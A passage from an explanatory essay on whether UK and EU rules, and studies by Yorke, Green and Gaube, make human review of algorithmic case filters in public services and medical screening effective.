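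A UK government framework recommends testing the triggers that hand a case to a person, and checking whether users without technical training can recognise false or irrelevant answers. Its example of a pass mark is that reviewers judge more than 80% of a sample of outputs acceptable. That mark may suit a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits, but it would be nearly worthless for a filter that looks for rare cases, because a filter that escalated nothing would pass easily.

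The UK documents mostly call for public bodies to check their own use of AI, while the EU documents give providers more responsibility for testing. A public body that builds its own filter on a bought-in model may be both provider and deployer, in which case the same organisation would choose the measures, set the pass mark and decide whether the filter had passed.

The study examines what the documents require, not what organisations do. It excludes drafts and the national guidance of EU member states. Yorke used AI tools to help code the documents and checked every entry. General duties to test a system and manage its risks may cover routing without mentioning it. Yorke suggests that organisations keep a short record of which rule sends cases to review, who is responsible for assessing that rule and what result would trigger further action. Such a record would at least let an outsider ask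 why the threshold was set where it is.

### Can reviewers do what the law expects?

Clearer rules would achieve little if people could not follow them. Ben Green makes this objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 such policies. He argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and they may override it when it is right. The policies can also do harm by making a faulty system seem safe enough to use, and reviewers can then be blamed for its mistakes.

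Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, but people can know about a bias and still be influenced by it. In Taib's small experiment, even breast screening specialists with long experience found far fewer of the cancers that the software had missed when they worked with it than when they worked without it.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify the choice and produce evidence that people could oversee the algorithm as proposed. The public or its representatives could then review what the agency submitted and reject it. For a clinic's filter, the evidence might include the share of seeded cases that the assistants caught. If they caught 15%, the clinic could no longer describe their reading as a safeguard.

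Gaube and colleagues also accept that oversight may sometimes be impossible, but they see it as a design problem that organisations can often solve. They distinguish three increasingly difficult goals: taking over when the software reaches its limits, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the person and software together outperform either alone. Reviewing the cases the filter does not escalate means detecting errors, which depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the reviewer is able to detect them and whether the available response works. An assistant who reads only the text that led to the filter's error may fail on the first two conditions, while a nurse who can open the patient's records and phone her has a better chance.

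They also divide the work among several people. In their example of software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, one clinician reviews the software's alerts, a senior radiologist audits decisions and a safety officer watches for changes in performance. This partly answers Green, because it does not depend on one person noticing every mistake. But it works only if the auditor sees some scans the software did not flag.

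Another reply is that the vagueness of "necessary competence" is not a fault in itself. Yorke draws on research into management-based regulation, in which the law requires organisations to develop their own controls. A hospital knows more than a legislator about which of its staff can recognise a stroke, and a fixed list of credentials could exclude capable people or soon go out of date. But regulators need enough expertise to examine an organisation's choices, and the power to reject them.

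Evidence from breast screening suggests that Green's claim is too broad if it means that reviewers add nothing. Danish radiologists found 14 cancers in scans that the software had rated low-risk. But they were senior specialists and had earlier images that the software lacked. A law that required only "a human" would have let the region replace them with almost anyone.
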